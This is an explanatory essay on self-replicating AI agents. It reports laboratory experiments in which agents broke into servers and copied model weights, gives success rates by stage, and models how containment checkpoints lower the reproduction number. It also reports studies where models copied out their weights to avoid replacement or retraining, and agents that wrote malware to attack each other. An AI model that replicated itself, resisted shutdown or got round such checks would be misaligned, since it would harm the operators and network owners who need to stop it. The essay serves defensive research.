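# Containment checkpoints for self-replicating AI agents

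## What is a self-replicating AI agent, and what would a containment checkpoint be?

A self-replicating AI agent is an AI system that sets up working copies of itself on other computers or accounts without a person doing it. An AI agent here means a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, browse the web, write files and work through a long task one step at a time. Self-copying programs are much older than language models. One kind, the "worm", spreads through a network by itself, and each computer it infects goes on to infect others. An ordinary worm can enter only the kinds of machine its author prepared it for, while an agent might work out for itself how to enter other kinds.

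A containment checkpoint is a point that replication must pass through, where a defender can detect and block it in time. Possible checkpoints include the company that trains the model, the model's release, the firms that sell access to it or rent out servers, and the machines where the copies end up. Which of these would work depends a good deal on the kind of copying.

### How an agent copies itself to a second machine

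In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) staged self-replication in a laboratory. They instructed an agent running on one server to break into a second server, which they had deliberately left weakly protected, and leave a complete copy of itself there.

The agent had to copy three things to the new machine. The largest was the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who has this file can run the model. The weights of the biggest model in the experiment took up about 119 gigabytes. The agent also had to copy its harness, the software that lets a model run commands, use tools and keep notes, and its prompt, the text that sets out its task. It then had to start inference, which means running the trained model to produce output. Inference needs memory and processors (two data-centre graphics chips for the biggest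 model, one for each of the smaller ones).

Air and colleagues counted a success only when the second server answered requests. That server then held a replica, a working copy of an agent that can act without the original and would keep running if someone unplugged the first server. Whether the replica then made a replica of its own was a separate, stricter criterion. A replica that answers requests but never copies itself is a nuisance on only one machine.

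An agent described as self-replicating may install a different model instead of copying its own. Air and colleagues also tested agents running on Claude and GPT models. These agents could not reach their own weights, which are stored on the developers' servers, so they installed Qwen, an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and run. Anthropic's researchers used a similar arrangement in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), the study that put the subject in the news in October 2026. As Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the large model that did the planning, GLM-5.2, stayed on a separate server throughout and set up a far smaller model on each target. Switching off that one server would presumably have ended the run. By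 the definition above, the small models were not replicas of the agent that installed them.

### Three kinds of spread, and one thing that is not replication

A weight-based replicator copies or downloads model weights and runs them on each new machine, as in the Qwen experiments. After the transfer, the copy needs only electricity and a network connection to look for its next host. Zhou and Freeman describe the weights as becoming part of the malware's payload, and they expect such a replicator to be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off. However, the weights are large, and Air and colleagues note that their method works only on targets with suitable graphics chips and enough disk space, which few internet-facing servers have. Because of this constraint, Zhou and Freeman wanted to know whether cheap household devices, such as television boxes and smart ovens, could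 serve as hosts instead.

An API-based replicator copies only its harness and instructions, not the model's weights. It calls a model run by a provider through an API (the interface by which one program sends requests to another). The essay *Personality Self-Replicators*, from early 2026, describes a harmless case with OpenClaw, a free and widely used agent framework. Alice asks her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to a server at a hosting company. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her account to rent the server, installs OpenClaw there, copies over the text files that hold its personality and instructions, and starts the second instance. Those files total around 50 kilobytes. The essay puts the weights of a large model at about a terabyte, some twenty million times as much.

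So little data is easy to move and hard to notice, but the copy still needs a host, a provider willing to answer its calls and, eventually, money, and any of these can be withdrawn. In the essay's estimate, shutting down an agent could be anywhere from simple to very difficult. The very difficult cases are agents that call an open-weight model and run on a network with no ordinary hosting company behind it.

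Instructions can also spread from agent to agent in messages. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed on OpenClaw that a single message could start a cycle in which one agent after another takes up the same instruction and passes it on. No model weights are transferred and no new agents start up. Instead, more of the existing agents act on the instruction, on machines their owners already run and pay for. Air and colleagues treat this as a different threat from models copying themselves. The difference matters a lot for containment because a defender who watches for new servers, new accounts or big file transfers would miss the spread.

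Self-replication differs from starting sub-agents, which has been ordinary practice for years. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested agents that could hand part of a job to a new sub-agent with an empty memory and exchange messages with it. An authorised sub-agent works within the account and limits that a person set up, and stopping the job also stops the sub-agent. Even one copy on a server that no person has agreed to counts as replication, whereas a thousand authorised sub-agents in one customer's account do not.

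It can be hard to tell what counts as replication. In many of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent started a sub-agent on the first server and had it do the copying. Only the copy that the sub-agent left on the second server counts as replication. BobClaw's twin is also hard to classify, because Alice authorised it but it would keep running if she deleted the original. A defender therefore learns rather little from counting running instances, and more from checking whether each one can be traced to a person who knows it exists and can stop it.

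### The stages of spread

The Czech news site volny.centrum.cz, in volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, divides the process in Zhou and Freeman's study into five steps, with the transfer of the weights as a step of its own. Moving the weights and getting them to run can just as well count as one, because some agents download the weights on arrival and carry nothing. That leaves four stages:

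1. **Find a target.** The agent locates a machine or an account that it might use.
2. **Gain execution.** It obtains the ability to run programs there, whether by breaking in, by renting the machine or by using access that somebody gave it.
3. **Establish inference.** It gets a model answering on the new host. A weight-based replicator must bring or fetch the weights and find enough memory for them. An API-based replicator needs only a working connection to a provider.
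4. **Continue from the new host.** The replica starts again at the first stage, without help from its parent.

An attempt that fails at any of the four stages produces no further copies, so a defender does not have to be strong at all of them. Mirai, an older worm that built a network of hijacked devices in 2016, tried default passwords and depended on methods prepared in advance for a narrow range of equipment. Zhou and Freeman worry that an AI agent could figure out unfamiliar devices by itself, which would let it get through the first three stages on more kinds of devices.

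The list fits a worm built on public weights. An agent running on a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, must also get the weights out before it can copy itself, which gives a defender one more chance to stop it. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, a set of tests that splits replication into obtaining resources, getting the model weights out, replicating onto new computing power and persisting there for long periods. Obtaining resources can mean paying for a server instead of breaking into one, in which case the seller can ask for the buyer's identity.

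### Where the vocabulary came from

Much of the language in this field comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its 2023 report, by Kinniment and colleagues, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA). A system has this capability to the extent that it can, on its own, make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its weights and harness on new systems, improve itself, and recognise when a strategy is failing and try another. ARA covers much more than copying, which a worm can do on stolen computing power without earning any money.

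The definition does not require that the system be able to steal its own weights or escape its developer. Kinniment and colleagues left this out because they wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if the weights had already leaked. They focused on replication because testers can say something about what one agent can do in an afternoon, but much less about what thousands or millions of copies might do over years while spending money to multiply, fine-tuning themselves or training their successors.

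METR returned to the subject in November 2024 with its rogue replication threat model, which, in Air and colleagues' summary, treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. A rogue agent is one that copies itself on its own initiative. Air and colleagues distinguish this from a worm that people release on purpose, and they also distinguish the capability to replicate from the propensity to try. How replication might begin matters for containment because a rogue agent built on a closed model would first have to get hold of its weights or rebuild them, whereas a person releasing a worm can start with a publicly available model and may have trained away any reluctance it had.

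### Four tests for a checkpoint

The word "checkpoint" already has two other meanings in AI. Engineers use it for a copy of a model saved partway through training. Anthropic used it in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy for a level of measured ability that calls for a closer look but does not by itself require stronger safeguards. This second meaning is related to a capability threshold, which is a level of measured ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Here, a containment checkpoint is a place where somebody can refuse to allow a copy, and it has to meet four conditions.

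Replication must not be able to go round it. If a second route exists, refusal on the first only redirects the traffic.

A defender at a checkpoint must be able to see a replicating agent pass and distinguish it from everything else that passes. Air and colleagues found this harder than the large size of the weight files suggests. Their agents moved the weights by several methods and configured each replica differently, and large model transfers are routine at any company that works with AI.

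Refusal has to come in time. In the same experiments, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median organisation needs 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a figure Air and colleagues take from the security firm Mandiant. At an hour per copy, an agent could replicate 240 times in a row in those 10 days. This overstates the agent's likely speed outside the laboratory, because the researchers told it where its target was, and they suspect that finding suitable machines would be the main bottleneck. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to need days to double its numbers, so it would perhaps double a few times before a defender who took 10 days detected it.

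Finally, someone must have the authority to refuse. A researcher who spots a replica on a stranger's server may have no right to interfere with it, but the hosting company does. Whoever holds that authority may still not use it when refusing would hurt their own interests, so it helps to call a checkpoint binding only if a refusal takes effect even when the party being checked would rather continue.

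A checkpoint does not have to catch every copy. Whether a population of replicas grows depends on its reproduction number, R, which is the average number of working replicas that one replica makes before someone disables it. If R is below 1, the population dies out.

The outgoing connection of the computers where a developer keeps an unreleased model is a good candidate, because the weights can't leave over the network any other way. The developer owns the equipment and can cut the connection. It can also slow the transfer with an egress control, a limit on what data or connections may leave a computer system. At 10 megabits per second, the speed of a slow home connection, a terabyte of weights would take a little over nine days to get out. But this checkpoint works only against weight-based copying of that one model. BobClaw's 50 kilobytes would pass through the same connection in a fraction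 of a second, and a model whose weights are already public can be copied without passing through it.

Removing an open-weight model from a public download site would block only some replication, although the site has the authority to remove the file and can do so quickly. In most of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the agent copied the weights from the machine it was already on. In a smaller share, it downloaded them from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Removing the model would block those downloads, but replicas that already had the weights could keep copying them to new machines. It would also block ordinary users, and the site's operators would struggle to tell a replicator's download from anyone else's.

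## How close are AI systems to replicating on their own?

AI agents have copied themselves from one machine to another in several laboratories, and one chain of copies crossed three continents without human intervention. But the researchers always made part of the task easy. Some gave the agent access to the target machine, some told it which machine to attack, and most chose targets with little or no protection. A success rate from one of these experiments is hard to interpret without knowing which of the four stages the agent had to complete on its own.

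### Early tests: access supplied, or the job in pieces

The first result to attract much attention came from Fudan University in Shanghai. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, the researchers ran ten trials with two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. (70B means 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights.) Llama produced a separate, working replica in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%. In one scenario, the agent had to detect an approaching shutdown and copy itself before it happened. In the other, it had to copy itself and set the copy to do the same. The agents overcame some obstacles on their own, for instance by restoring missing files, killing conflicting processes or restarting the system.

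The paper's title said that AI had passed the "self-replicating red line". *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, an essay in reply, accepts that the system copied its weights and harness and adapted when something went wrong, but notes that it did not technically meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. In March 2025 Pan and colleagues, also at Fudan, reported 70% success with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B. Air and colleagues point out that this agent had direct access to the target machine from the start, so it had to get a model running there but did not have to find the machine or break into it.

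*RepliBench*, a 2025 test suite from Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers more of what self-replication requires but tests each part separately, through 86 tasks in 20 families. They tried it on five of the leading models of the time and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many components and were improving rapidly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families.

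That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because a task counts as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An agent that had to complete several such tasks in a row, with one attempt at each, would nearly always fail.

AISI has since measured a steep rise in success on self-replication tasks, from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to December 2025 figures cited by Air and colleagues. The rise suggests that tasks nearly every model failed in 2023 had become fairly routine two years later. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* labels these tasks "simplified self-replication" and groups them with other tests of autonomy, so the 60% is not an estimate of the chance that a model could spread across the internet.

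### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested breaking into a machine and copying a model onto it as a single task. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, mostly with two containers (sealed-off software environments that behave much like separate machines) on one server. The agent ran in one container, and the other held a small web application with a single weakness and no defences around it. The researchers told the agent which target to attack but not what the weakness was. The agent had to find the weakness, take full control of the target, copy the weights across and get a model running there.

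The Claude and GPT agents did all this in one session. The open-weight models split the work between two agents, one to break in and one to do the copying, because a single agent would have run out of context (the amount of text a model can work with at once).

The table gives the share of runs that reached each point, excluding runs in which the model refused the task. The Claude and GPT agents all installed the largest Qwen model, not their own.

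| Model | Runs without refusal | Controlled the target | Got weights there | Started the model | Replica answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 37 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 36 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 47 | 96% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | 85 | 91% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
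| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | 36 | 94% | 81% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% | 33% |

The Claude and GPT agents failed at the third stage, establishing inference, and hardly ever at the break-in. Opus 4 took control of the target every time but transferred the weights in only 8 of 36 runs. GPT-5 transferred them in 20 of 47 runs but never started the model. Opus 4.5 started the model in 26 runs, but only six of those replicas answered. So practically all of the progress from 6% to 81% over nine months came in the stages after the break-in.

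This is somewhat unwelcome news for defenders. In 2025, the difficulty of getting a large model to run on an unfamiliar machine was an unplanned obstacle that stopped most attempts. By February 2026, the best agent in the experiment usually overcame it. The break-in column doesn't show whether agents improved at breaking in, because the targets were so easy that even the oldest Claude and GPT models succeeded close to 100% of the time.

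The open-weight models failed at more varied stages. Qwen3.5-122B took control of the target in 30 runs, but in half of them it never started the second agent meant to do the copying. Three of the 15 second agents could not find the model files, three more could not move them, and the other nine produced a working replica. Qwen3.6-27B failed to get login details in 20 of 48 runs. It broke into the target in the other 28 and moved the weights in 27 of those, but it failed to start the model in 11 of the 27.

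Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to overfull context or timed-out transfers, not to limits in the models' abilities. They did not tune the harness for any open-weight model or train one for the task. If they are right, better software around the same models would raise these rates.

The samples are small, so Opus 4.6's true rate in this set-up could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%, and GPT-5.4's from about 20% to 50%, using the method Air and colleagues use for their error bars. The gap between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 is far too large to be due to chance, but the tie between GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B at 33% shows only that they are roughly comparable.

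Counting refusals as failures lowers some models' success rates considerably. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 runs, so its success rate over all runs was 15%. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124, which lowers its success rate from 19% to 7%. Opus 4.6 refused only 4 of 40. Refusals also varied erratically between targets. Qwen3.5-122B refused most runs against the first target, none of 114 against the second, and 78% against the third. Air and colleagues suspect that the name of one target triggered refusals. A defender could hardly rely on a safeguard that varies this much with the wording of the task.

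### Can the copies make copies?

To test the fourth stage, Air and colleagues saved the target machine as a successful agent had left it and had the replica on it attack a second machine with a different weakness. They then did the same with a third. Again excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second machine and 6% at the third. The replicas were not noticeably worse at breaking in. They took control of the new target more than 90% of the time, and most failures again came afterwards. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate that an agent with one attempt at each machine would get through all three about once in a thousand tries.

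The more striking demonstration used Qwen3.6-27B and no saved machines. Air and colleagues rented four virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to an agent on the first machine. The agent broke into the second machine, copied its weights and harness there and started the replica with the same prompt. That replica did the same to the third machine, and the next replica did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, before the researchers stopped it. According to Air and colleagues, the cheaper type of graphics chip in the chain rents for one to two dollars an hour.

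No replica in the chain had to search for a target, because the researchers had arranged for the next machine to appear under the same name every time. Air and colleagues present the chain as a demonstration and give no success rate for it. At the 33% that the same model managed in the containers, three successes in a row would come up about once in 27 attempts. Still, it settles the question of whether a replica set up entirely by an agent can do the same again. (Air and colleagues also published a simulator for exploring how such copying might compound.)

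### A worm that tries again

An agent on a real network could keep trying after a failure. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a prototype worm that ran for seven days on an isolated virtual network. The network included Linux and Windows machines and smaller connected devices, with weaknesses common in company networks. The worm used an open-weight model that fits on one graphics chip for its reasoning. It reached half the network in about five days.

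Guan and colleagues also found a way around the shortage of suitable hosts. Machines with graphics chips ran the model, while weaker machines ran only a lightweight agent that sent queries to a captured machine running the model. This design combines features of weight-based and API-based replicators. Many of the copies carry no weights, but they don't depend on a company that could cut off their access.

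Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, gives the worm's success rates by stage: about 80% for detecting a weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for replicating afterwards with the aid of helper tools, or about 37% overall. According to passages Clark quotes from the paper, a rate like that can be enough because when one replica fails against a machine, another tries later with a fresh line of reasoning. If every attempt had an independent 37% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 75% after three attempts and 90% after five. Real attempts are surely less independent than that, since a well-patched machine will resist all of them for the same reason. But repeated attempts also matter for the low rates reported by Air and colleagues, since a 6% success rate offers little protection if the agent can keep trying all week unnoticed.

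Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their test conditions made the worm's task easier. Every machine on their network could reach every other one, which they call a worst case, and they think even basic network segmentation would limit the worm substantially. The worm exploited known weaknesses and misconfigurations, so it did not need to discover new ones. It also did not try to hide. However, it could exploit newly published weaknesses within hours of disclosure, while companies often take much longer to patch them.

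The worm was slower than ordinary worms because it needed hundreds of model calls for each target, so defenders would have had days to respond. Guan and colleagues expect that time to shrink as hardware and models become more efficient.

Other researchers can't easily check these results. Guan and colleagues withheld the model's name and the details of the harness, and they plan to share their code only with researchers they have vetted. That is a sensible precaution with a working worm, but it means that only one team's report supports the 37% figure.

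### Television boxes and the forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman's study for Anthropic, published on 12 October 2026, looked at much more modest devices. One part tested only the hardware. CoinGape's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models May Soon Be Capable of Self-Replication* reports that the researchers ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with about 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android television boxes working together, which cost about $55 each. In another test, a nine-billion-parameter model ran on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

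These tests showed that cheap devices can host a model, but did not show a model taking over such devices. To make one more copy of the model that ran on 15 boxes, a replicator would need to capture about 15 devices that can reach one another. A nine-billion-parameter model would be easier to host, but presumably worse at breaking into devices.

A separate part of the study tested whether AI could spread across a simplified network of eight machines. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that Anthropic had removed some of the security steps for these tests. Because GLM-5.2 directed everything from its own server, the trials show that a large model can spread smaller ones across a network, but not that the smaller models could keep spreading without it.

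In Zhou and Freeman's tests, models with under 30 billion parameters completed many of the individual steps of self-replication but struggled to carry out the whole process. Models of this size are the ones that would fit on household devices.

Differences in hosts and tasks most likely explain why Air and colleagues got a different result with Qwen3.6-27B, which is also under 30 billion parameters and produced a working replica in a third of its runs. Their targets were servers with data-centre chips, ready to run this kind of model, whereas an agent has to work out how to get anything running on a smart oven. Small models can apparently replicate on suitable hardware.

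Anthropic forecasts that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026, with small weight-based replicators following soon after. It published the forecast 11 weeks before that deadline. A fair test would need a model of under 30 billion parameters to go through every stage on ordinary devices, without a larger model directing it. According to Gulf News, Anthropic stressed that it had not shown a rogue system spreading across real household devices.

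Air and colleagues' results give the forecast some support. Between two successive versions of Qwen with the same number of parameters, the break-in rate rose from 36% to 81%, and the rate of working replicas rose from zero to 13%. That is fast improvement for a small model, but it comes from one pair of models on an easy target, and the forecast depends on the trend holding on devices that are much harder to use. A success in a simplified test seems possible by the end of 2026, but the evidence so far is thin for a replicator that could keep itself going on real household devices.

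### Soft targets and heavy files

Security specialists who spoke to the newspaper that ran *‘No one has done this in the wild’* found the Palisade experiment interesting but not alarming at this stage. Jamieson O'Reilly, who specialises in offensive security (attacking systems to test them), compared the test environments to "soft jelly". In remarks quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, he valued the research but expected far less frightening results in a real company with even a medium level of monitoring.

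Air and colleagues concede that their targets lacked the firewalls, limits on repeated requests and intrusion detection that a real deployment would have. Each target application also held login details for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely do, so a real attacker would typically need extra steps. They respond that break-in skills are advancing separately, and that their work is about what happens after a successful break-in. They also point to Anthropic's Mythos model, which found and exploited real weaknesses and escaped a closed test environment, though it copied no weights.

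The experiment shows that a break-in can now lead to a working replica without human help. But a worm needs every stage to succeed in the same run, and nobody has yet measured how often that happens against a defended network. Guan and colleagues came closest, using more varied machines and realistic weaknesses, but they too did not divide the network into segments.

The other common objection is the size of the files. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the experts argue that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, thinks replication is currently infeasible for a model as powerful as Mythos because of the resources it would need.

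This objection seems right for the largest models, and Air and colleagues agree that the most capable ones may need specialised infrastructure. It is weaker for the models that actually replicated, whose weights took up at most 119 gigabytes. A transfer of that size should still stand out at a company that rarely moves models. But most of the copies in Guan and colleagues' design would leave no big files for a defender to find. The worm did leave other traces, such as the same login details used on many machines, but a version built to hide might not.

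Opinion on the Anthropic study was similarly divided. Hindustan Times' *Claude maker Anthropic warns AI models can replicate themselves by 2026 end* reports that some security experts questioned how likely such scenarios were, while others were more worried. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver, one of the more worried experts, shared Zhou and Freeman's concern about the lack of a central off switch.

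### Would an agent replicate without being told to?

In all of these experiments, the researchers instructed the agent to replicate. BGR criticized the first Fudan study for this, remarking that it is no surprise when an AI does as it is told, and the criticism applies equally to the later experiments. They measure ability, which is whether a system succeeds if it tries, rather than propensity, which is whether it tries without being told to. A high score on one is not evidence of a high score on the other.

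Evidence on whether AI systems are inclined to replicate is patchier. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure. According to Air and colleagues' summary, over half of the models tried to replicate. Such clusters are designed to let software start and stop copies of programs, so starting another copy there is a much smaller step than breaking into a stranger's server. The result suggests that an agent may replicate when doing so looks like a good way to do its job, but it is weaker evidence that an agent would try to get away from its operators.

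In 2024, Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they were about to be replaced. The same year, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then took the opportunity to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Both teams had designed the situation to provoke the behaviour. AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations, even as models' measured ability to replicate rose.

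A stranger case from 2026 involved no threat to the agents. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a test in which several agents on one virtual machine, unaware of each other, each had to translate the same system into a different programming language. They noticed conflicting activity and, within four hours, wrote self-replicating malware to attack one another. The malware copied code but not models, so no agent replicated by the definition used here. But the agents wrote self-copying software during ordinary work, without being asked to.

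Air and colleagues argue that AI agents could become more inclined to replicate. Companies are training agents to pursue longer tasks with less supervision, and an agent with a long task does better if it keeps running, controls more resources and is hard to shut down. An agent might therefore come to preserve or copy itself as a means to almost any goal. The argument goes back at least to Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper on basic AI drives. Its weak point is the assumption that training produces the behavior that would help an agent, and the absence of spontaneous replication attempts at AISI gives some reason to doubt that this has happened in today's models. Air and colleagues also say that current systems may not yet have persistent motives to replicate.

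*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) is more cautious still. The review assessed 19 studies on whether they measure what they claim to measure, whether they cover it fully, and whether their results would apply in the real world. Only two dealt with autonomous replication, and their results conflicted. The reviewers rated this evidence "speculative", below the "weakly plausible" they gave the evidence on strategic deception.

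Uuk and colleagues explain that the rating describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. It covers only systems available by the middle of 2025, which excludes all the models that did well in the Palisade experiment. The later experiments would probably strengthen the evidence that AI systems are able to replicate, but they would add little about whether systems are inclined to, because the agents were following instructions. None of the 19 studies scored highly on how well its results apply to the real world, and the reviewers doubt that any responsible study of the most dangerous abilities could. Researchers would have to release an agent on the open internet to observe how it spreads there.

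Whether an AI system is inclined to replicate hardly matters when a person releases it as a worm on purpose, because that person supplies the motive. Air and colleagues expect both criminals and state-aligned groups to have reasons to do this. These attackers would still have to find enough suitable machines with weak defences, which no experiment has yet tested at scale.

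## How much must checks stop for replication to die out?

Defenders can let some copies through as long as the reproduction number, R, stays below 1. The number they can let through depends on how often replicas try to copy themselves, how often they succeed and how long they last. Nobody has measured these for an AI agent on real networks, but a calculation with invented numbers can still show how they combine and which checks would lower R the most.

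### A model with three numbers

Let *a* be the number of attempts that one replica makes per day, *p* the chance that an attempt produces a working replica, and *L* the average number of days before someone disables a replica. The reproduction number is then:

R = *a* × *p* × *L*

Suppose, for illustration, that a replica lasts 10 days and makes 4 attempts a day, each with a 10% chance of success. It then makes an average of 0.4 new replicas a day, or 4 over its lifetime, so R is 4.

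R shows whether the population grows, but not how fast. Every day the average replica adds *a* × *p* new ones, while defenders disable a share 1/*L* of those that exist:

growth per day = *a* × *p* − 1/*L*

In the example, the daily growth rate is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the population doubles in about 2.3 days (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.3). After 30 days, one replica grows to about 8,000 on average. Any single outbreak could go differently, because defenders might catch the first replica before it copies itself. If they are equally likely to find any replica on any day, an outbreak has a one in four chance of dying out when it starts from one replica, even when R is 4, and about a one in a million chance when it starts from ten.

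Limiting how many connections a machine may open, or how many accounts a customer may create, lowers *a*. Anything that makes an attempt fail, such as a software patch, an egress control or a hosting company's ID check, lowers *p*. A check that stops 60% of attempts lowers *p* by the same amount whether it acts at the break-in or when the agent tries to start the model. Finding and shutting down replicas lowers *L*, as does cancelling the account that an API-based replicator depends on.

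Safeguards that make an agent less likely to start replicating may leave all three terms unchanged. They delay the first replica but don't necessarily slow the spread that follows. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a similarly large gap between starting a harmful plan and continuing one. The agents they tested carried out a prohibited action in 0–5% of runs on normal tasks, but in 40–95% of runs when given another agent's harmful work in progress and told to continue. Wu and colleagues wrote the harmful work into the agents' context themselves and did not observe a chain of agents passing it on. Still, the result suggests that *p* could be high for instructions that spread by message, even among agents that would hardly ever think of the harmful plan themselves.

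### Combining two checks

Replication dies out only if checks stop more than 1 − 1/R of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. When R is 4, they must stop more than 75%. A single check may not stop that many, but two weaker ones together might. If two independent checks each stop 60% of attempts, 16% get past both (40% of 40%), which lowers R from 4 to 0.64.

| Illustrative case | R | Growth per day | Population |
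| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checks | 4 | 0.30 | doubles in 2.3 days |
| One check that stops 60% | 1.6 | 0.06 | doubles in 11.6 days |
| Two independent checks that each stop 60% | 0.64 | −0.036 | halves in 19 days |
| Two 60% checks that stop the same attempts | 1.6 | 0.06 | doubles in 11.6 days |
| No such checks, but replicas last only 1.6 days | 0.64 | −0.225 | halves in 3.1 days |

A population that halves every 19 days shrinks very slowly. If 1,000 replicas existed when the two checks came into force, the population would take more than six months to fall to one, and the replicas would make about 1,800 more in the meantime. Shortening a replica's life from 10 days to 1.6 would give the same R as the two checks but reduce 1,000 replicas to one in about a month. Blocking new copies leaves the old ones running, so defenders who want an outbreak to end soon also need to find and disable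 existing replicas.

Two checks can also overlap. If both look for large file transfers, they will tend to stop the same weight-based replicators and miss the same API-based ones. In the worst case, the second check stops nothing that the first missed, and R stays at 1.6. Most real pairs would partly overlap, so R can't be calculated just from the 60% that each check stops when tested alone. In the example, the second check would have to stop more than 37.5% of the attempts that pass the first to bring R below 1. A defender should therefore test the second check on attempts that the first missed.

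A check can refuse most attempts and still fail to contain an agent that makes many of them. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) models agents that can start other agents with the same tools. If each agent makes eight requests to start another, R falls below 1 only when the surrounding software approves fewer than one request in eight (12.5%). The population reached 100,000 agents in 21% of simulated runs when the software approved about 14% of requests, and in 97% of runs when it approved 37.5%.

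Takashita also tested a cap on the total number of agents. When R was 2, a cap of 4,096 prevented every run from reaching 100,000, which was inevitable because 4,096 starts cannot produce 100,000 agents. A cap is still practical because nobody needs to judge which requests are harmful, but someone must be able to count every start and refuse any beyond the limit. A provider or an agent platform may be able to do this for its own customers, but nobody can do it for replicas on strangers' machines.

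### Protecting some machines but not others

Defenders might protect some machines completely and leave the rest as they are, instead of stopping a share of attempts everywhere. If a replica picks its targets at random and a share *c* of machines is protected, a share *c* of its attempts fails. R becomes 4 × (1 − *c*), which is below 1 only if *c* exceeds 75%.

If the agent can tell which machines are unprotected, it spends all its attempts on those, and R stays near 4 until they run short. Suppose there are a million suitable machines and 90% are protected. If the agent targets machines at random, R is 0.4 and the outbreak dies out. If it picks its targets, it can spread through the remaining 100,000 machines, at first doubling every 2.3 days. Its population would level off at about 75,000 within two months, assuming that machines remain vulnerable after defenders clean them. The protection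 limits the damage by keeping 900,000 machines out of reach, but it does not stop the outbreak.

A real agent would probably fall between these cases. It can look for signs that a machine is poorly defended, but looking takes time, which lowers *a*. The 75% figure should therefore be treated as a minimum.

### How fast and how widely defenders had to act against Code-Red

Defenders faced a much faster version of this problem in July 2001, when the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 web servers in 14 hours. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated what it would have taken to contain the worm, with each infected machine trying ten random internet addresses a second. The paper counted a defence as completely effective if, with 95% certainty, it kept the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours.

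They compared two defences under ideal conditions, with every machine taking part. One was a blacklist, which blocks all traffic from a machine once defenders know it is infected. It worked only if defenders reacted within 20 minutes of each infection. That limit follows from the model above. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion addresses, an infected machine making ten random tries a second reaches a vulnerable one roughly every 20 minutes. A machine blacklisted sooner will, on average, have infected fewer than one other, so R is below 1.

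The other defence was content filtering, which blocks traffic that matches a known pattern in the worm's code. Defenders using it had two hours, because a single pattern was enough to stop every copy. But as Moore and colleagues point out, a worm that keeps changing its form could require a separate pattern for each infected machine, and filtering would then work no better than blacklisting.

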